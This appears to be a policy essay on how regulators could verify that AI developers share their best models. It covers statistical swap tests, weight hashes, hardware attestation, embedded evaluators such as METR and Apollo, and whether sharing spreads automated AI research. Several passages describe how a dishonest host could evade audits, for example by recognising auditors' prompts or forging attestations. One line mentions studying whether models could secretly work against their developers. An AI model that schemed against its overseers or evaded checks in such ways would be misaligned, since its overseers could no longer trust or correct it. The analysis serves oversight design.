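A legislature that receives a frontier model can't easily check that it got the model the law requires. The developer might serve a different model under the same name, serve the right model in a weaker form than its own staff use, or keep a better model undisclosed. Inexpensive statistical tests can often expose a swapped model, and careful benchmarking can expose a weakened one. To find an undisclosed model, outsiders need access to records and people inside the company.

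### Testing for a swapped model

Users of a hosted model see only the text it returns. The host could save money by running a smaller model, or a quantised version of the promised one, which stores each weight less precisely. Because a language model's output is partly random, a single odd answer doesn't prove that the host has done this.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole samples of answers. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers, she counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is the average number of matches within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two samples. If both sources run the same model, answers match across the samples about as often as within them,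 so the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, the auditor can repeatedly pool the answers, split them at random and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected altered versions of a model, such as quantised ones, a median of 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap between unrelated models, even when the auditor could compare only characters, but missed about a quarter of those between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

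Newer tests are even cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others even when they are supposed to choose at random, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

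Customers seem to encounter fake models, at least on the grey market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint test. On one set of medical questions, a Google model scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Most of these resellers are anonymous, and a large developer has more to lose by cheating paying customers, but it might be more tempted to cheat a rival that a court has ordered it to serve.

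Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a dishonest host could pass these tests. Software trained to tell quantised models from the originals was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The matching test also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version. A host that recognises an auditor's questions can use the promised model for those and a substitute for everyone else. Auditors can do better by comparing the exact probabilities a model gives to each possible word, but they need their own copy of the weights and a host willing to reveal the probabilities.

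The tests can also wrongly flag an honest host. Miao and colleagues found that a change to the hidden instructions or settings can be enough to make a service fail even when it is running the right model.

All these tests compare a model with a trusted copy. Anyone can use the weights Meta published for Llama, but for a closed frontier model the only reference is the developer's own service. An outsider can therefore check whether a cloud company is really reselling Claude, but not whether Anthropic's customers get the model its researchers use. To check that, someone trustworthy would have to put the same questions to the internal system.

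### Committing to a set of weights

Cryptography offers stronger evidence. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A developer could give a regulator the hash of the model it had promised to share, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights. The regulator could then compare it with the hash of the file the developer shared, so the developer couldn't pass off another file as that model.

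A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file produced a particular answer. The host could show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates mathematically that the answer came from the committed weights without revealing them. Such proofs have been far too slow for everyday use. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a proof time of under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger and process millions of requests a day.

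Proofs would be more practical as spot checks. If a host used a substitute model to produce a fifth of its answers, a regulator who later demanded proofs for 20 randomly chosen answers would catch the substitution about 99% of the time. The host would have to keep enough records to reproduce any answer, and the regulator would have to choose the answers after the host had given them.

Hardware attestation slows a model down much less. Some chips have a sealed area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. A user can check the signature and compare the hash with the one the developer promised. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The chip produced 2.9% less text per second when handling 64 requests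 at a time, and 15.4% less when handling one. The wait for the first word grew by 9% to 16%. These are 2025 figures for one chip, so they are only a rough guide to a frontier model, which runs on many chips whose connections also need protection.

Attestation means trusting the chipmaker instead of the host, and it is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with such access could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the sealed areas in Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access. Inspectors could respond with tamper-evident seals and surprise visits, but the method would then no longer be purely technical.

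An inspector who could get into the data centre could also use hashes in a simpler way, to compare the file on the servers that staff use with the one on the servers that outsiders use. If the hashes matched, both groups would have the same weights.

### Comparing what insiders and outsiders can do

Identical weights can give people very different capabilities. A model does more with better tools, fewer safeguards or a larger reasoning budget (the amount of computing it may use on a problem before it answers). What it can do also depends on context management, which is how the surrounding software selects the information kept available to the model during a long task.

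*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores from the same day on a test made up of small games with unexplained rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models. A developer that shared its weights but kept a harness like OpenAI's for itself could leave outsiders 37 points behind on this test, even though they had its best model.

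A regulator therefore has to compare complete systems, not just weights. Suppose the internal system can answer 60% of a certain kind of question and the shared one 55%. The regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each system answers its own random set of questions, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

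The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the scores vary by chance, and the last term is the difference squared. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

The regulator needs fewer questions if it gives both systems the same ones, because only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the internal system alone is right on 10% of the questions and the shared system alone is right on 5%, about 470 questions are enough.

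Asking a model 1,530 short questions is affordable, but running 1,530 simulated cyberattacks may not be. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, with only ten attempts per model, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 succeeded three times. Two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Regulators will therefore tend to have the weakest evidence about the capabilities that worry them most. Counting how many steps of the attack each model completes would help, because even failed attempts would then provide some information.

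A developer that has to prove it isn't holding anything back also has an incentive, unusual in model testing, to make its internal system score low. It might give the testers a version without the tools its researchers rely on. Testers should therefore copy the set-up from records of real staff work and take at least some of the tasks from that work too.

### Looking for an undeclared model

Nobody can benchmark a model without knowing that it exists. Even repeated searches that find no undeclared model can't prove that a company told the truth about which model is its best, although finding an undeclared model would prove that it lied.

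Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, and they distinguish between checking that a country's declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. The inspectors who checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel before 1991 missed a secret effort to enrich uranium elsewhere. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons, declared its stock of nuclear material in 1991. Its government wanted people to believe the declaration and helped the inspectors, but they still spent about two years comparing it with old production records before they reported no sign that anything was missing.

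An AI company's closest equivalent to production records is an account of its computing power. Inspectors could estimate how much the company has from its chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity use, then ask it to list the jobs that used that computing power. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check the list. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the company would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of a run to confirm that the fingerprints came from it.

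The account would have to be very complete, because one that covered 95% of a company's chip use could still miss an entire frontier model. Suppose a company has a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and running at 40% efficiency. Over 90 days, the 50,000 chips missing from the account could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, which exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53.

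A company can also make a declared model much better with further training, which takes far less computing power than building a new one and looks like ordinary research. Compute accounting is best at ruling out a secret model trained from scratch on a huge scale.

Usage logs could help with the rest. If each internal server recorded the hash of the model it ran and which staff used it, an auditor could look for hashes missing from the declared list. She could also compare the logs with the compute accounts, since a model that hundreds of researchers use all day needs many chips, but a model that ten people use occasionally would be easy to miss. There may also be too many records to check. The three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at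 all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### Examiners inside the companies

When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, all the non-public evidence came through the company, in the form of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee, can look for evidence herself.

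In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking in outside examiners and called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share design details when they really matter, after an internal review. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it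 can remove some kinds of confidential information, and METR may object in public.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An examiner with private data can therefore dispute a developer's description of its models, and a duty to share would need examiners who can do this. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Confirming that a list of models is complete should need fewer redactions, since METR could state its conclusion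 without explaining how any of the models work.

Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) and the company's monitoring.
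- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

All of this safety work is useful, but none of it is meant to find out whether OpenAI has a better model that it hasn't declared.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo would also make an undeclared model hard to find. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An undeclared model is most likely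 to come up in casual messages or in a conversation with someone the company didn't choose. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

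METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. This shows that companies will let outsiders test unreleased models. To be sure it had seen the best ones, METR would have needed a way to check what other models the companies had.

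The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators and auditing in his principles for federal legislation, and a law could let a regulator assign the evaluators. Even that might not be enough, since federal examiners worked inside Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The regulator's own review in 2017 found that it had known about some 700 whistleblower complaints as early as 2010.

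Evaluators can also be a security risk. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to several developers' internal models is an obvious target.

### Sworn statements

A law could also make executives swear that their list of models is complete. American law has required something similar for company accounts since 2002, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

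The wording of the developer's signed statement would matter a great deal. An executive could sign "this is our best model" with a fairly clear conscience even if the developer had an unshared model that was better at mathematics but worse at programming. It would be harder to get away with falsifying a list of every model that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train, or that more than 20 employees used in a month, with each model's hash and date of first use.

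Any limit on how long a company may keep a model to itself depends on the model's development dates, and the blog techtrenches.dev complains that outsiders can't check Anthropic's. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model from November to January, but nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or will see training begin. Its 14-day waiting period has the same weakness, since Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check which jobs use a new model during that time.

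The blog's author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus provides a weak form of sworn statement, but only for facts that matter to investors and only for companies that sell shares to the public. An embedded evaluator could check the dates for any company that let her see its training records.

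### Employees who know

Sworn statements deter lying only if someone might expose the lie, and that person is most likely to be an employee. Some of what the public knows about internal models already comes from anonymous sources, such as those for Axios' November report.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of that law. A researcher who reported that her company had a better model than it admitted might not be protected, since a hidden model isn't necessarily dangerous and SB 53 doesn't require the company to share it. A law requiring sharing would have to protect anyone who reported a breach, including contractors and former staff. It could also cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, and pay rewards large enough to compensate for lost shares in the company.

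The more people know about a model, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each of them has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 78% if 50 people know and about 14% if five know. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and those who own shares in the company all have the same reason to keep quiet, so the real chance for a large group is probably lower.

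If AI systems take over an AI company's research, as Forethought expects, fewer people may need to know about its best model. Whistleblowing would then become less reliable just as exclusive control became more dangerous. A law could counter this by requiring companies to give a minimum number of employees, from several teams, access to every model used internally.

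## Whether sharing spreads the automation of AI research

Sharing a model that can do AI research might be a mistake, even if inspectors could confirm that a developer had shared its best model. AI that improves AI is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become permanent, because each model helps to build the next. If the law covered such models, every recipient able to train models could speed up too, and there could be several runaway developers instead of one. But exempting these models would leave the most dangerous monopoly in place.

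### Labour, experiments and methods

The severity of this dilemma depends on what a recipient can do with the model. AI research takes labour, which includes having ideas, writing code and interpreting results. It also takes computing power, because testing an idea usually means training a model with it, and training methods, including knowledge of what has already failed. A shared model supplies only the labour. A rival developer already has the computing power and training methods needed to use that labour for AI research, but a hospital would not.

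An AI model that multiplies research labour by ten may raise research output by much less if the number of chips stays the same. Economists often start with a Cobb-Douglas function. If output depends equally on labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, this function gives output as K^0.5 × L^0.5. When both inputs start at 1 and L rises to 10, output rises to √10, or about 3.2 times its old level.

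That function assumes that the two inputs can replace each other fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and lower when each input is of little use without the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same tenfold increase in labour gives

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Even unlimited labour could only double output at this elasticity, because the researchers would be waiting for experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas, output has no such ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises it tenfold.

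The higher the elasticity, the more dangerous both sharing and withholding become. Recipients gain more speed from a shared model, and a developer that keeps the model to itself pulls ahead faster.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, they could presumably substitute one for the other. The resulting estimate was 2.58, at which ten times the labour would produce about 4.6 times the output.

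But frontier models were growing too, so an experiment at close to full size needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows as well.

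Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could invalidate both results if it changed. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

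*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use similar values, from 0.5 to 0.67. However, Tadepalli's figure describes how far progress on some research tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The figure therefore can't show whether the answer is nearer to 2.58 or to zero. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by randomly varying how much labour and computing power their teams get, though they admit this would be expensive.

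### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. According to Tadepalli, the index divides the work into 378 categories and weights each by the staff time spent on it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes its scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At the "leads" level, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

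By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the 26% includes the work that matters most to progress.

Having AI do a large share of the work also doesn't guarantee a large gain in speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, though METR's estimate of the effect of AI help came close to that.

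OpenAI went further in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Willison (2026) describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use, measured by cost, which rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, they used it heavily for about a month before any customer had it. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean the AI was more useful.

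Results from a public contest were more modest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because people had already found the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. On this view, a shared system would help its recipient only until the easy improvements ran out.

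### Whether the loop sustains itself

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That could be true without self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that would keep accelerating without additional people or chips. To assess whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, they multiply three effects: how much extra research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve models, and how much better models add to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than one.

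From published data, they estimate the first effect at 1 and the second at about 6.5, so the third must be greater than about 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which it gained roughly 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

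Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably well short of sustaining itself. They also think the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result by asking what would happen in the long run if past rates of improvement continued. To sustain the acceleration, AI would have to become able to do more research tasks and also get more work out of each chip. In the main estimate, doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum needed is 2. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of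 them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

A recipient of a shared model gets its current abilities immediately, but not the means to keep improving them. An outsider with hosted access but no training methods gets a single boost to its research. A rival developer can use that boost to improve its own model, then use the improved model to make further improvements.

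When AI speeds up AI research, the feedback loop can lengthen a developer's lead even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies could become large gaps in power. METR, reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, thought the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. A sharing rule that took effect only at full automation would therefore probably come too late.

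### Forbidding research use

A developer could share the model under a contract that forbids AI research. It couldn't easily remove the model's ability to do that research, because so much of the work is programming, and the same skills help a bank rewrite its payment software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to using agents that could edit whole files.

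Deciding which experiment to run next is more specific to research, but models are getting better at that too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They expect AI to speed up easily checked work first, including software, mathematics and improving algorithms. Models will therefore probably keep gaining programming and research ability together.

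The contract therefore has to govern what people use the model for. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, and a list like this could help lawyers define the forbidden uses. The host would still have to guess the purpose of each request, because a university training a model to read X-rays and a company training its next frontier model may need help with the same error message.

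Rare violations are also hard to pick out. Suppose one coding session in a thousand serves a rival's AI research, and a monitor catches 90% of those sessions but wrongly flags 2% of the others. About 96% of the flagged sessions would be innocent, and somebody would have to separate them from the real violations. According to Raj, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases.

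Monitoring works better when there are only a few known recipients. A legislature's oversight office has no reason to train a large model, so a request to speed up a training run would stand out. But a rival developer would want the model mainly for AI research, so banning that use would come close to refusing to share.

### From permission to use to a rival model

A recipient that can't use the shared model for research might instead distil it by recording its answers to many tasks and training its own model on them. The recipient needs a fairly capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, but it doesn't have to discover how to produce the answers. Permission to use the shared model would thus let the recipient make another that the original developer doesn't control. The copy will probably be weakest at work that the recorded answers didn't cover, which may include long research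 projects, because examples of them are expensive to collect.

The extent of distillation in 2026 is uncertain. The Manhattan Institute writes that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts to distil American models and then published the resulting weights. It adds that the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms. These accusations come from one side of a commercial and political rivalry, but American developers seem to take the threat seriously. The institute says they keep even their older weights private partly because they fear distillation.

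The best-known accusation is the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Fable came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last few weeks of Kimi K3's development. That may be long enough to teach a nearly finished model some valuable skills, but Moonshot must have developed most of the model's capabilities by other means, perhaps including distillation of older models.

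A duty to share with rivals would make distillation easier. A company that distills a model in secret has to disguise its accounts, and the host can close any it finds. A rival with a legal right to the service could openly send enormous numbers of requests, and the host would have to show which ones were meant for training a copy.

### Sharing results instead of the model

The developer could keep the model to itself and share only what it produces. Outsiders would never use the model, so nobody would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, and distillation would be much harder because outsiders couldn't choose the questions. This works well for a medicine or a mathematical proof but badly for AI research, where the result may be a better way to train models. Any company with enough chips could apply a published training method immediately, so sharing the result might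 spread the acceleration of AI research faster than sharing the model would.

New training methods also seem to help the largest developers most. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that the main stage of training became about 1.5 times more efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. Over three years, those rates compound to about 3.4 times and nearly 16 times. Publishing such methods could help a rival developer or a hostile state a great deal, but a university much less.

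A developer could instead publish only its safety results, such as a way to detect hidden loyalties. This would help other developers without speeding up their AI research much. But only the developer that built the model could ask it new questions, and its lead in everything else would keep growing.

### Sharing among developers under the same limits

Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He concedes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. A law could require companies to share their research models, but only with companies that accept the same limits. All of them could then use the best model, but only within those limits.

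Only some limits avoid the problem of separating research from programming. Inspectors could enforce a cap on the size of training runs by accounting for chips, without asking who or what wrote the code. A waiting period like Anthropic's is harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what staff use the new model for.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how AI chips could enforce common rules, even between countries that distrust each other. Each chip would carry a second processor that could let others verify claims about what the chip had done and would do. The idea is still a proposal, and countries would first have to agree on a design that none of them could secretly control.

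These devices would probably enforce limits on development better than they would contain a shared model. Aarne and Petrie think a cheat would have to compromise many chips to get around rules on AI development, while one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. They suggest that inspectors examine about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one, so other safeguards would have to protect the model's weights.

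Distillation would matter less within such a group, since a member that copied the model would still have to obey the limits. But developers outside the group wouldn't be bound by them, and if they were close behind or obtained a copy, they could keep accelerating while the members held back. The members would then be under pressure to abandon the agreement.

### Overseers without the chips for experiments

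Auditors could have the same model as the developer's researchers but very few of the chips that research experiments need. They could use the model to read the developer's code, look for hidden loyalties and test which research tasks it can do. Because the shortage of chips would limit the auditors' research, this approach doesn't depend on separating the model's research ability from its programming ability.

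How well this contains the ability to automate AI research again depends on the elasticity. Suppose the auditors had as much research labour as the developer but 1% of its computing power for experiments. By the earlier calculation, they could produce about 2% of the developer's research output at an elasticity of 0.5, 10% at an elasticity of 1 (Cobb-Douglas) and 35% at Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate. These figures overstate the danger, because the auditors would have no frontier model of their own to improve and would need a lot of inference compute to run that much AI labour.

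The shortage of chips would weaken the audit too. To find out whether AI had doubled a developer's pace, auditors might have to repeat some of the developer's experiments at full scale. They could do this on the developer's machines, but a regulator should approve the large jobs, since the developer could otherwise block unwelcome tests.

Even if chips are limited, embedded evaluators may learn training methods that would be very valuable to a company with plenty of chips. Anthropic limits what METR can see of its models' design, which reduces this risk but makes it harder for METR to judge how fast the next model will improve. A law could give evaluators fuller access and bar them from working for a rival for a year or two afterwards, but some of the best candidates would then refuse the job.

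## Whether equal access to models equalises power

Auditors who have few chips can't do much AI research with a shared model, which makes them safer recipients. But the shortage also limits their other uses of it, including the oversight that was the reason for sharing. A legislature's office and a developer can hold identical weights and still be very unequal in power, because what each can do with the model depends on how much computing power it can pay for.

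### What computing power buys

The holder of a model can use inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model, to run more copies, run them faster or let them reason for longer. Each additional copy can take on a different task. Faster copies need more chips to produce the same amount of text, because a server normally handles many requests together, which gets the most text out of each chip but slows every request down. Longer reasoning lets a copy try several approaches and check its work before it answers.

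If one holder of a model has 100 times the inference compute of another, it can run 100 times as many copies, or ten times as many that each reason ten times as long. If a job has 50 steps and each depends on the one before, extra copies hardly help, but faster ones do.

Output usually grows more slowly than the number of copies, because copies have the same ideas, spend effort on coordination and run out of easy tasks. A simple way to allow for this is to raise the advantage in copies to a power, *a*, that is less than one:

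advantage in output = (advantage in copies)^a.

If a holder's output is proportional to the number of copies it runs raised to the power *a*, then 100 times the copies produce 10 times the output when *a* is 0.5, and about 25 times when *a* is 0.7. To produce half as much as the developer, a recipient would need a quarter of the developer's copies at 0.5 and 37% of them at 0.7. Both values of *a* are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured it for work like planning a political campaign or defending a network.

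Sometimes a single success matters more than total output. Suppose each attempt to break into a military network had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. A holder of the model who could make only one attempt would have a 2% chance of getting in, while one who could make 100 would have an 87% chance of getting in at least once.

### One model at two budgets

A mathematics test gives some idea of what extra spending buys. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, picked by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who considered them important and difficult. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours to work.

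GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, in a run that cost roughly $20,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. The original limit would have cut off every solution to the three additional problems, since each cost more than $300.

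Eleven times the money therefore bought 2.5 times as many solved problems, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4. This figure is very rough, because some of the money went on solving the same problems again, and Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol and are not a score. There were also limits to what spending could achieve, since all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Having the better model mattered too, since the four other models solved nothing on the budget with which Astra solved two problems.

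By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI published from an unreleased model. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained such results. Unless a company reports how much computing it used for each proof, outsiders can't tell how much the result depended on a better model and how much on more computing.

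### Ord's argument about inference

Until reasoning models appeared in late 2024, most customers of an AI company got much the same service. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a homeless man drink the same Coke, and said that AI was no longer like that. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that OpenAI charged ten times more for access to the versions that used the most inference compute.

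By one estimate, using ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute, though the gains often level off after inference has grown a hundredfold or a thousandfold. If developers get more of their progress this way, having the weights matters somewhat less, because a thief or a recipient still has to pay to run the model. For example, if a new model needs 100 times as much inference as an equally capable one that relied more on training, an office whose chips could have run 200 copies can run only two.

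Ord makes an exception for people who want help with only a few tasks, such as making a biological weapon. They don't need many copies, and longer reasoning may make more models capable enough for their purposes. This is a problem for supporters of sharing, because a shortage of chips would hold back an oversight office more than a terrorist. The office needs many copies every working day, while the terrorist might need one copy for a month.

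*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, said that inference scaling lowers the importance of open-weight models. A later version added "somewhat". The weaker claim seems right, since the strongest models can also benefit from longer reasoning.

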